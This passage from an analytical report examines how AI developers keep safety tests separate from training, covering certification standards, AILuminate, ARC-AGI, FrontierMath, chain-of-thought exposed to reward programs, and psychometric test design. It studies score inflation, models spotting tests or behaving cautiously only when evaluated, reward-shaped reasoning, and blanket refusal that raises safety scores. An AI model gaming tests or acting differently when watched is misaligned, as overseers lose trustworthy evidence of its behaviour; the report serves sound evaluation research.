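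The international standard for such bodies, ISO/IEC 17024, is less strict. Its third edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), came out in March. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), allows one organization to offer both training and certification, but treats this as a threat to impartiality. The organization must document the threat and show how it reduces it, keep its certification processes independent of the training, and avoid suggesting that its own students have an advantage. It may not require its own course if an equivalent one exists. Examiners may not examine candidates they have trained unless the organization can show how it controls the conflict of interest.

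The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American guide to good testing practice, deal more with secrecy. The 1999 edition, quoted in Sacramento State's *Test Security*, makes people who use a test responsible for protecting its materials "at all times", and the 2014 edition keeps that rule. The 2014 edition is still current and has been free to read since 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. AERA and NCME, two of the three associations behind it, are working on a revision.

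There is little evidence that separating trainers from examiners makes certification more accurate. ANSI's *How Are Certifications Supported by Standards?* points to a fall in food safety incidents after the industry introduced accredited certification. ANSI sells copies of ISO/IEC 17024, so it has an interest in the claim. More importantly, the fall could have come from the training, the exams or something else, and testing the effect of separation would require comparing programs with and without it. The risk of leaks is a better argument for the rules. Kaplan needed 22 people to reconstruct much of the GRE from memory, but an employee who had written the exam could have done it alone.

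### Applying the rules to an AI developer

Under NCCA's rules, a researcher who writes sycophancy tests should not also write sycophancy training data, and should wait before moving from tests to training data. Few AI developers have described anything like this. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its Opus 4.5 report itself. It also hires workers through outside platforms to carry out safety evaluations and to choose between model responses, which is a common source of training data. Anthropic does not say in the report whether the same person may do both.

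When Anthropic assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, one team runs the tests and writes a report, and a second team independently criticizes it. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer then decide which level of safeguards the model needs. The second team may well catch mistakes in the tests, but the arrangement doesn't stop people who know the tests from working on training. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results, but two company employees made the decision. An NCCA certification board, by contrast, must have a voting member who represents the public.

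Certification programs publish an exam's topics, and often each topic's weight, and keep only the questions secret. This does little harm if the topics cover the whole job, because a candidate who prepares for every topic has learned the job. Programs therefore have to study what the profession involves before designing an exam. A list of AI failures has no comparable basis. If it covers four of the ten situations in which a model flatters users, a training team that knows the list can inflate the score without seeing any questions. A firewall between the test writers and the training team protects the questions, but the list will still shape both the test and the training if both teams work from it.

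### Four arrangements for AI tests

AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closest to a professional exam. It covers 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test in each language. MLCommons administers the official test itself.

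The practice prompts are openly meant for training. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* describe one version of the practice test as a tool for repeatedly adjusting a model to the benchmark. Another version lets developers prepare with the same private grading system MLCommons uses in the official test. Developers may not publish their practice scores.

This keeps the official questions secret but does not make them very different from the practice questions. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, several suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons divided them into a public set and a hidden one. The two sets are therefore close to parallel forms. A model that had only memorized practice prompts would do worse on the official test, but one that had learned to handle the suppliers' kind of prompt would do well on both. In the school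 district that changed its test, pupils did as well on a parallel form as on the original, though they did much worse on other math tests.

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles in which a model has to work out a rule from two or three examples. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some of the puzzles and tests companies' models on a "semi-private" set that it does not publish. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the semi-private puzzles have to pass through those servers. The same is true of AILuminate, whose software sends prompts to a model one at a time. In both cases the tester relies on the developer not to keep the questions.

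A dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, shows what can happen when an AI developer pays for a test of its own models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on it for o3. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid the research group Epoch AI to create the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this. In January 2025 Epoch AI said that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI was also preparing a smaller set whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company that agrees not to train on a test can still use it to choose between versions of a model, which can also inflate the score.

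Government institutes write some of their own tests. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes sabotage scenarios that the institute built and gave to Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models. AISI started from Petri, testing software that Anthropic had released publicly, so the tests were not wholly independent of the developer. AISI's additions made the models much less likely to consider that they might be in a test.

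| Test | Who has the questions | Who sees the scores | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate practice test | Everyone | The developer | Intended for adjusting models |
| AILuminate official test | MLCommons, though prompts pass to the model's host | The developer, and the public if MLCommons publishes them | The grade can guide the next version |
| ARC-AGI semi-private set | The ARC Prize Foundation, though puzzles may pass through developers' servers | The public | The score can guide the next version |
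| FrontierMath in early 2025 | Epoch AI and OpenAI, except for some solutions | OpenAI, which announced its own result | OpenAI agreed not to train on the problems |
| AISI's sabotage scenarios | AISI, which has published descriptions | AISI and Anthropic, then the public | No published rule |

None of these arrangements prevents a developer from learning from its score. Publishing a detailed account of a test helps developers as well as other researchers. Once AISI has described a scenario about sabotaging safety research, any company can write a thousand similar ones for training.

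### A mistake about the training data

The ARC-AGI arrangement proved useful when Anthropic misreported how it had trained Opus 4.5. The company first said it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the older version of the test. In a correction dated November 24, 2025, it said it had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test puzzles.

The mistake undermined a graph in the original report, which showed scores on the public test puzzles even though at least some of them had gone into the model's training. Anthropic replaced it with scores on the semi-private set, where the ARC Prize Foundation had measured 80.0 percent. That score remained usable despite Anthropic's mistaken statement about the public puzzles, because the model had not trained on the semi-private ones. When someone else holds the questions, readers don't have to rely as much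 on what the developer says about its data.

The hidden puzzles still had the same form as the public ones, so the 80.0 percent score measures how well the model solves this kind of puzzle after practice. The model scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which it had no specific training for. That test is also harder, so the gap between the two scores does not show how much the practice helped.

### Reasoning exposed to the reward

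Another separation failed at Anthropic, though no one intended to train on a test. Researchers read the reasoning that Claude models can write before they answer, looking for signs that a model is deceiving someone or suspects a test. Anthropic's policy is to keep this reasoning out of training. If the program that calculates rewards could see it, the model might learn to write only thoughts that earn a high reward. The reasoning would then be weaker evidence of why the model acted as it did, much as a test score is weaker evidence after training on the test.

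Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects several such failures that Anthropic disclosed. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward program in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, different error exposed less than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of its training. Opus 4's reasoning was exposed too, apparently because the company had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority.

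Redwood, which researches AI safety, guesses that many teams were building training tasks separately and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It proposes two checks:

1. Someone reads 100 randomly chosen examples of exactly what the reward program receives. This person has to know that the model's reasoning should not be there.
2. A program takes completed training episodes, changes only the reasoning and calculates the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the reward program can probably see the reasoning.

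The first check would almost certainly have caught the larger error. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random examples include none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,200. But if only 0.01 percent are faulty, 100 examples have about a 1 percent chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 30,000 examples. The automated check is better suited to such rare errors. Redwood also suggests taking extra samples from the most influential parts of training, such as the end.

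Redwood, an outsider, guesses that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training would have taken one person about two weeks. Its post calls these estimates wild speculation. Checking is also harder before the first training run, when there may be no representative sample of tasks to inspect.

The damage may have been limited because, as Redwood notes, Anthropic did not rely heavily on the models' reasoning when it assessed their risks. One Redwood researcher thinks Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but doubts that these accidents are the main reason. The broader concern is that a company can have the right policy and still fail to follow it for several models in a row.

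Developers could audit their safety training in a similar way. A search for matching text would miss a honeypot scenario with new names and emails, so a person would have to read a sample of the training data and compare it with the tests. If 1 percent of the data resembled a test, a sample of 100 examples would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one such example, and a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance. That person would need access to both the tests and the training data, so by NCCA's logic they should write neither.

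### Can outsiders test a model properly?

Outside testers know less than the developer about a model's training and use. They may spend weeks on a failure that the company already understands, or build a scenario that looks unrealistic to the model. They will also probably set off the provider's abuse detection if they send thousands of harmful requests to a commercial model, so MLCommons (2026) makes agreements with companies to let its prompts through. These agreements may create another problem, because the company can then tell which requests belong to the test.

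*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google pilot that uses encryption in a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model, with partners including MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Previously, either the testers had to send their prompts to the company or the company had to hand over the model. In the pilot, the prompts and the model both go into a protected computing environment. Google cannot see the prompts, and the testers cannot see the model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work.

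This technical protection is better than a promise not to keep the prompts. But it protects only against copying, and a shared list of failures could still inflate the score. Hiding the weights also rules out experiments like Anthropic's on Sonnet 4.5's tendency to classify prompts as tests.

AISI's work suggests that the lack of context is a smaller problem than it may seem. The institute built a simulation of work inside an AI company, then checked how realistic it was against records of its own staff using Claude. Any large customer could run the same check. Outsiders cannot find out for themselves which situations the developer used in training, but the developer could tell them without seeing their tests, and they could then choose different situations.

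Official guidance recommends some independence in testing. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, calls for qualified outside evaluators to test the most capable models, with exceptions such as when a company cannot find any. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Because both provisions concern who does the testing, a company could satisfy either with an outside team whose questions closely resembled its training data. To avoid this overlap, independent testers also need to know about the training.

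### Mistakes in secret tests

Anyone can find mistakes in a public test, an advantage that secret tests lack. For example, in one part of the public test τ²-bench, a model handles customer service for an airline whose rules forbid changes to the cheapest tickets. Opus 4.5 noticed that the written rules allowed passengers to upgrade to a better cabin and then change their flights. The test counted this as a failure because the expected response was a refusal.

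Anthropic corrected this and other faults and sent the changes to the test's creators. On the original version, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same, at 70.1 and 70 percent. On the corrected version they scored 87.8 and 77.4 percent, so the faults had hidden a difference of about 10 points. Anthropic stood to gain from a correction that raised its models' scores, but the test is public, so other people can check whether the changes were fair. If the test had been secret, its owner would have had to find the faults without Anthropic's help.

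MLCommons responds by keeping its prompts private and opening its methods to criticism. It plans to record who wrote each prompt, when, how and why, to have people review cases that are difficult for its automated grader, and to replace prompts when data show that they no longer distinguish well between models. It cites BenchRisk, an outside rating of 26 AI tests, which gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for how long its results should stay useful, compared with a median of 5.

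The public practice prompts also help, because critics can examine them to judge what the hidden ones are like. This works only if the two sets are very similar, but that similarity also makes practice on the public set very effective for a developer. A hidden set that differed more from the public one would be a better check on training but harder for outsiders to criticize. Publishing the hidden questions after their last use, as Texas did with its school tests, could solve this problem, provided that the next set does not resemble them too closely.

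MLCommons also plans to let volunteers from its member organizations write prompts, alongside its own staff, hired specialists and approved members of the public. Having more authors should make the prompts more varied and harder to predict. But some members are AI developers, so a volunteer could write test prompts and also work on safety training. MLCommons' announcement describes how it will train and approve contributors, but mentions no waiting period like NCCA's.

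### What a score gives away

A developer can still adapt to a hidden test by taking it repeatedly, though less detailed results slow this down. Ten pass-or-fail results have only 1,024 possible sequences, while ten results on a five-grade scale have almost 10 million. If a single report gave one of five grades for each of AILuminate's 12 hazard categories, there would be about 244 million possible reports. Most of these would never occur, since similar models get similar grades, but a developer can use category grades to decide where to add training data.

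That information also makes a test useful. A company that learns only that its model failed cannot tell whether to work on privacy or self-harm, and users may be worse off if it guesses wrong. A sensible compromise is to give developers detailed results on practice questions and only a pass or fail on the hidden ones. AILuminate already separates the two kinds of test, but running its practice test with the private grader creates another leak. Developers can learn from the practice results which phrases the grader accepts, and a model trained to use those phrases may score better on the official test without giving safer answers.

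*NCCA Standards Revision Updates*, by Fandel, Fabrey and colleagues, lists a requirement that certification programs justify how many retakes they allow and how long candidates must wait between attempts, given how much of the exam's content candidates have already seen. A similar rule for AI tests would limit how often a developer could submit versions of the same model and require new questions after a certain number of attempts. It would have to count attempts across the whole company, since its teams can share their results.

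## Building safety tests that training has not touched

Keeping test questions secret does little good if they closely resemble the training data. A developer also has to write questions that differ from that data and show that they do. Some of the steps for doing this have been tried on models, while others come from examinations or rest on reasoning alone.

| Step | Where the support comes from |
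|---|---|
| Plan the test with a blueprint | Examinations, plus evidence that models' scores differ between categories |
| Divide items by template, generator and author | Reasoning from experiments that trained models near a test |
| Build three forms and check that they are parallel | Examinations |
| Link scores when the forms change | Tested on models, using tests of ability |
| Hold whole categories out of training | Tested on models, on a small scale |
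| Log each use of an item and retire it at a limit | Examinations |
| Generate fresh items | Tested on models, with ambiguous results |
| Draw items from real use | Developers' practice |

### A blueprint for the test

Exam makers usually begin with a blueprint, a plan for how many questions to give each topic and skill. For a safety test, the blueprint can combine failure categories with situations and formats. Suppose a developer chooses four categories, including sycophancy and deception, and five situations, including health advice, programming and handling a company's email. With three formats (a single question, a long conversation and an agent task), there are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations. Ten items for each combination make a 600-item test.

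One cell would be sycophancy about a health decision in a long conversation. The blueprint requires ten items for that cell, even if no user has ever complained about that behavior. Crossing the lists therefore helps cover parts of the domain that a developer's list of known failures misses, but it cannot add a category that nobody has named.

Models' scores differ so much between categories that a score in one cannot replace a score in another. *aiXamine* (2026), a system for testing models' safety and security, found that Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories of one test and below 70 in three others. Across tests of resistance to jailbreaks, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 47 points.

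The blueprint also needs cells where the right response is to help. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the answers of up to 192 models to eight public safety tests. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests that looked harmful. A training team could therefore improve a model's score on a test of harmful requests by making it refuse almost everything. Truthfulness had almost no correlation (0.01) with how readily models refused, so a single average safety score would hide how a model did on each.

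### Dividing the items

Splitting one large set of items at random is the simplest way to make two forms, but nearly every template would end up in both, and training on one form would prepare the model for the other. If ten items share a template and a coin toss assigns each one to a form, the chance that all ten land in the same form is only 1 in 512.

The developer should therefore assign each whole template to a single form. Different templates can still resemble each other if the same language model filled them in, because a model given similar instructions tends to reuse plots, names and phrases. Templates written by the same person can also share habits, such as always making the tempting option obvious. The safest approach is to have separate groups write the forms, using different language models and without seeing each other's work.

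A random split produces forms of about equal difficulty. Forms written by separate groups are more independent, but one group may write much harder items than another, so the developer has to measure how the forms differ in difficulty.

### Three forms

With three forms, the developer can use each for a different purpose:

- The open form is for the training team, which can read the prompts and responses, look for causes and even train on the items.
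- The closed form is for release decisions. The training team learns only whether the model passed.
- The reserve form stays unused until the closed form wears out or gives a result that somebody doubts.

People outside the training team should hold the closed and reserve forms. If each template produces five items, building three 600-item forms takes 360 templates.

Before training starts, the developer has to check that the forms are parallel:

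1. It collects reference models that have not trained on any of the forms or on material written from their templates. These can include models from other companies and copies of its own model from before safety training.
2. It runs every reference model on all three forms, several times per item.
3. It compares the failure rates for each model and each group of cells. Equal averages are not enough, because one form could be harder on sycophancy and easier on deception.
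4. It replaces templates that make one form harder, then repeats the check.

Some of the reference models have to give unsafe responses, because two forms that almost every model passes will look parallel however different they are. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that 67 of 77 models gave safe responses to more than 95 percent of the prompts in one public test. A developer may therefore need to train a few models to respond unsafely for this check.

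The reference models should also come from several companies, because an item can be harder for one family of models than for another of equal ability. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for such items in five tests of knowledge and reasoning. They rescored the models using only the half of the items that differed least between families, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same. They chose the items using one set of models and ranked another, with no owner in both sets.

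Overall rankings hardly changed. But among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31 to 47 percent swapped places in four of the five tests. Only 11 to 25 percent did when the items were split in half at random. Test forms that are parallel for Llama models may therefore not be parallel for Claude models, and a one-point difference between two companies' models means little.

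### How much of a gain carries over

Suppose a model fails 20 percent of the items on both the open and the closed form, or 120 out of 600. The developer then trains it on material that resembles the open form.

| | Open form | Closed form |
|---|---|---|
| Failures before training | 20% | 20% |
| Failures after training | 3% | 9% |
| Gain | 17 points | 11 points |

The open form shows a gain of 17 points, of which 6 are missing on the closed form. About 35 percent of the apparent gain (6 ÷ 17) did not carry over. The standard error of the 6-point gap, which is its typical error due to chance, is

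√(0.03 × 0.97/600 + 0.09 × 0.91/600) = 0.0136, or 1.36 points.

The gap is 4.4 times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

This calculation makes two assumptions, one of which is that the forms are equally difficult. If the two 20 percent scores were the only evidence for that, they would add an error of about 2.3 points, and the gap would be only about 2.2 standard errors. Comparing the forms on several reference models beforehand makes the result much more reliable.

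The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, but a model tends to pass or fail items from the same template together. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 and there are five per template, 600 items provide only as much information as 200 independent ones. The standard error rises to about 2.4 points, so the gap is only about 2.5 standard errors. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) proposes clustered bootstrapping for estimating accuracy. To apply it here, a program would draw whole templates at random, with repeats, recalculate the gap, and do this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows the real uncertainty. Adding templates reduces that uncertainty much more than adding items to existing ones.

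The closed form may still overstate the model's safety if the same people wrote both forms. Their closed items will contain the same kinds of temptation as their open ones, so training on the open form will also improve results on the closed form. Suppose outside authors wrote a third form from the same blueprint, equally difficult before training, and the trained model failed 14 percent of it. Only 6 of the 17 points would have carried over to the third form, so 65 percent of the apparent gain would be missing instead of 35 percent. Even the third form would not test situations that the blueprint leaves out.

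### Linking scores when forms change

A developer that replaces a worn-out test form has to determine whether a change in scores comes from the model or from the new form. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) gives the example of Hugging Face's public ranking of language models, whose first and second versions used mostly different tests, so their scores cannot be compared.

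Examiners often solve this by putting some of the same questions, called anchors, in both forms. Suppose last year's model failed 10 percent of the old form and 12 percent of the anchors, and this year's model fails 14 percent of the new form and 11 percent of the anchors. This year's model is 1 point better on the anchors but 4 points worse on the full form, so the new form is probably about 5 points harder.

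In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues tested a more elaborate version on more than 400 models. Whenever they added a new set of questions, they kept the estimated properties of the earlier anchors fixed, so old and new scores stayed on one scale. With 100 anchors per set, they could predict a model's score on the whole set to within 2 or 3 percentage points. All but one of the sets tested knowledge and reasoning, where a wrong answer is easier to define than in most safety tests.

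Anchors are a risk in a safety test because the tester reuses them. If they get into the new model's training data, its 11 percent failure rate on them will be too low. The tester will then wrongly conclude that the new form is harder and adjust the score too far in the model's favor. A few leaked anchors can therefore distort the score on hundreds of other items, even if none of those items leaked.

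In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the same language models answer all the subsets of a large test, and their results link the subsets. Examiners can rarely do this with people, who don't have time to answer every question. A safety tester can keep a set of old models and run them on each new form, so the forms need no items in common. These models must not have trained on material similar to either form. If last year's model did well on the old form because of such training, the new form would look harder than it is.

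### Item response theory and the shortage of test-takers

Comparing average failure rates ignores differences between items. Item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models behind adaptive exams, estimates each item's properties separately. In the version most common in this work, the chance that a model responds safely to an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination. If b is 0 and a is 2, a model with θ = 1 responds safely 88 percent of the time and a model with θ = −1 only 12 percent. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62 and 38 percent, so the item distinguishes the two models much less well. A developer who knew a and b for every item could match the forms closely.

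Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) used a simpler version, the Rasch model, which assumes that all items discriminate equally well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say this assumption does not suit safety tests, because they found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of their eight tests.

Researchers have so far used IRT on models mainly to shorten tests. Spagliardi and colleagues had a program choose the most informative items for each model, as an adaptive exam does. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, six items per model produced a ranking that correlated 0.91 with the ranking from the full test. On SafetyBench, the method had not reached a correlation of 0.90 after 3,000 items, while about 556 randomly chosen items did reach it.

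Short tests save money, but they have the same exposure problem as adaptive exams. Training on the few items the program tends to select could change a model's rank without changing its behavior on the thousands of others. A short test is reasonable for frequent checks with open items, but a poor choice for a release decision.

IRT also needs many different test-takers. An exam may have thousands, but a developer has only a handful of its own models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 18,000 combinations of conditions, based on six real tests. The methods that could handle large tests often gave unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates of item properties when there were few models or their abilities were unusually distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites this study for the finding that 30 test-takers are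 too few to estimate item properties well.

The problem also appears in real safety data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly split their set of models in half and estimated the items' properties separately in each half. On AdvBench, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28 percent of that discrimination in the other, because many had ranked that high by luck. Adding assumptions about which values are plausible, which pulls extreme estimates toward the middle, raised the figure to 68 percent.

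A developer cannot make up for the shortage by querying the same model more often. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that repeated queries reduce the noise in one model's answers but add no independent test-taker. Related models don't fully count as separate test-takers either, because the usual uncertainty calculation assumes that models answer independently. A developer may learn little more about an item from twenty checkpoints of one training run than from two or three.

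The estimates also describe the items only in relation to the models tested, as Spagliardi and colleagues warn. An item that clearly separated the models of 2025 may be useless once every new model passes it. A developer with six models of its own would do better to compare whole forms and groups of cells, or to borrow about a hundred models from elsewhere if it wants item-level estimates. Habba and colleagues needed roughly that many for reliable results on one collection of tests, although 25 were enough on another.

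IRT may also help to spot models that have trained on part of a test, because a model that passes hard items while failing easy ones has an unlikely pattern of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this method on models told that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes only for one kind of harm or when a certain phrase appeared. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of ordinary models, it caught at least 80 percent of the cases of selective caution, but only 35 percent of those in which the model was cautious throughout. Training on a few templates might leave a similar uneven pattern, but the researchers tested only instructions in the prompt, and training could produce subtler changes.

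### Categories held out of training

New templates can show whether training generalizes within a category. To find out whether it generalizes to failures nobody trained against, a developer has to leave whole categories out of training and test the model on them. This directly measures h from the earlier formula, the improvement in the part of the domain that training did not cover.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind with a safety classifier, a program that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The researchers chose four of 16 risk topics at random and removed every training example about them. On three of the four, the classifier did about as well as a version trained on all the data. Four topics are too few to show how often a classifier would do this well on topics missing from its training, and recognizing a harmful prompt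 is easier than behaving well as an agent.

Choosing the topics at random was a good decision, because a developer that picks them itself may hold out the ones it expects its model to do well on. A developer may also be tempted to drop a category afterwards. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tested fine-tuned models on categories of harm missing from their fine-tuning, for example by training on harassment and testing on chemical and biological harm. The paper left copyright out of the test because even fully safety-trained models did badly there, probably because the training examples covered it poorly. That may be sensible when comparing training methods, but a safety tester is looking for categories that training missed and that models fail.

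Categories also overlap. A request to frighten a neighbor with a homemade weapon involves both harassment and violence. If it is labeled only "harassment", removing everything labeled "violence" would leave it in the training data. Someone has to read a sample of the remaining data to check whether the category is gone.

### A log of every use

A log can record what developers have learned from each test item. Each entry would give the model, the date, who saw the responses, how detailed the reported result was and what decision followed. It would identify the item's template, generator and author, so that using one item also counts as exposure of related items.

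A developer should retire a template at once if, for example, any of its items enter the training data or someone who writes training data reads the responses. In ordinary use, the developer can limit how many candidate models it tests on a closed form, based on how much bias it will accept. Suppose several candidates all have a true failure rate of 9 percent and the form has 600 independent items. If the developer releases the candidate with the best score, that model's measured failure rate will on average be about 7.6 percent with five candidates and 6.8 percent with 20. A developer that can accept an error of 1.5 percentage points could therefore test about five candidates before replacing the form.

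The true limit may be lower if the team uses each result to design the next candidate, or if the items share templates. Software should fill in the log automatically for all of a developer's teams, because people forget and make mistakes. Anthropic, for example, made a mistake when describing its ARC-AGI training.

### Fresh items from a generator

A developer could also avoid reusing items by generating new ones for every test. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried this in *SDEval* with safety tests for models that read both text and images. Their software changes existing items by replacing words, adding typos, mixing languages, inserting objects into a picture or drawing a new picture from a description. Another model checks that the meaning stays the same.

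On one test, the share of fully safe and responsible answers fell for all 17 models. It fell from 40.4 to 24.7 percent for GPT-4o, from 56.4 to 51.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 39.0 to 21.4 percent for the open model InternVL-3-78B. Wang and colleagues see the drops as a sign that models had memorized safe answers to leaked test items.

The results don't establish that. For the main comparison, the researchers chose the kinds of rewriting that had lowered safety the most in earlier trials. One of them, FigStep, is a known jailbreak that moves the request from the text into the picture, so the new items were harder as well as newer. In a trial with another InternVL model, adding an instruction to answer step by step reduced fully safe answers from 40.2 to 31.0 percent. That prompt still contained every word of the original, so a model that had memorized the item should still have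 recognized it.

A control would separate the effect of exposure from the effect of rewriting. The developer would write new items, keep them private and rewrite them with the same software used on the published items. If scores then fell by 15 points on the published items and by 12 on the private ones, about 3 of the 15 points might be due to exposure and the rest to the rewriting.

Rewriting also leaves the basic situation unchanged, and a generator that writes new items will still produce some kinds of situation more often than others. If the same generator also writes the training data, the new test items will differ from that data only in wording. Generated items are therefore most useful for replacing worn-out ones in an open form. For the closed form, the developer needs a generator, instructions and authors that have had no part in training.

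### Items from real use

Safety tests can use real conversations, as Anthropic's sycophancy test does. These conversations were not written as test questions. They look real to a model, and they include situations that nobody thought to include in a test blueprint.

Existing conversations are harder to use for testing rare failures. If one conversation in 2,000 contains a suitable temptation, a developer has to search 1.2 million to find 600. A search that large would need an automatic filter, and a filter built from known failures will mostly find similar failures. The developer should therefore add some conversations chosen at random, even though most of them will be uneventful.

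Developers also train on real conversations, so test items taken from them can overlap with the training data. Dividing the conversations by user and by date helps, because one person often asks similar things many times. Privacy limits what a developer can show to outside testers, who may have to work with rewritten versions. If the developer picks conversations because an old model failed in them, that model will look unusually bad. The developer should either compare new models with each other on those items or choose conversations by topic, without looking at the old model's responses.

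### When the held-out category is dangerous

The main objection to holding out a category is that the released model then has no training on it. A developer that skipped training against helping with biological weapons, just to get a more accurate measurement, would put people at risk. The categories whose scores matter most are also those where a gap in training could do the most harm.

The conflict is smaller if the developer holds out only part of a dangerous category. For example, it can train the model on requests about biological weapons in most situations and formats, and reserve certain templates, authors and a few situations for the test. The model still learns to refuse obvious requests, and the test measures how well training generalizes within the category. The test cannot show how the model would handle a failure that nobody anticipated.

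Rotating the categories left out of training can provide some evidence of how well safety training generalizes to an untrained category. The developer divides its categories into five groups and makes five copies of the model from before safety training. It trains each copy on four groups and tests it on the fifth, leaving out a different group each time, then averages the results to get an estimate. The developer also trains a sixth copy on all five groups and releases that one. Statisticians call this method cross-validation.

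This approach requires six rounds of safety training instead of one, and the result measures the training method more than the released model. Leaving out a different group in each new release would require less training, but every released model would have a gap in its safety training. A developer that reuses its data could also hold out each group only once, because a group added to the training data stays there for later models unless someone removes it.

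In theory, training on principles lets a developer leave test-like scenarios out of training without leaving the model unprepared, if it works as well as Anthropic's advice data did. But Anthropic's result depended heavily on the quality of the answers, and training directly on a specific jailbreak may defend against it better. Relying on principles alone would therefore be risky for the most dangerous categories.

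The developer could also hold out some categories, record the model's final scores on them, and then train it on all the remaining safety data before release. Users would benefit from the full training, and the held-out scores would measure how well the earlier training had generalized.

Nobody has measured the model that users get, and late training can have side effects, such as Gemini's needless requests for clarification. The developer could run the reserve form before release to look for damage. A much worse score would be a clear warning, but a better one would be hard to interpret if the late training resembled the form. Late training also uses up the held-out data, so the developer has to write new items for those categories before testing the next model.
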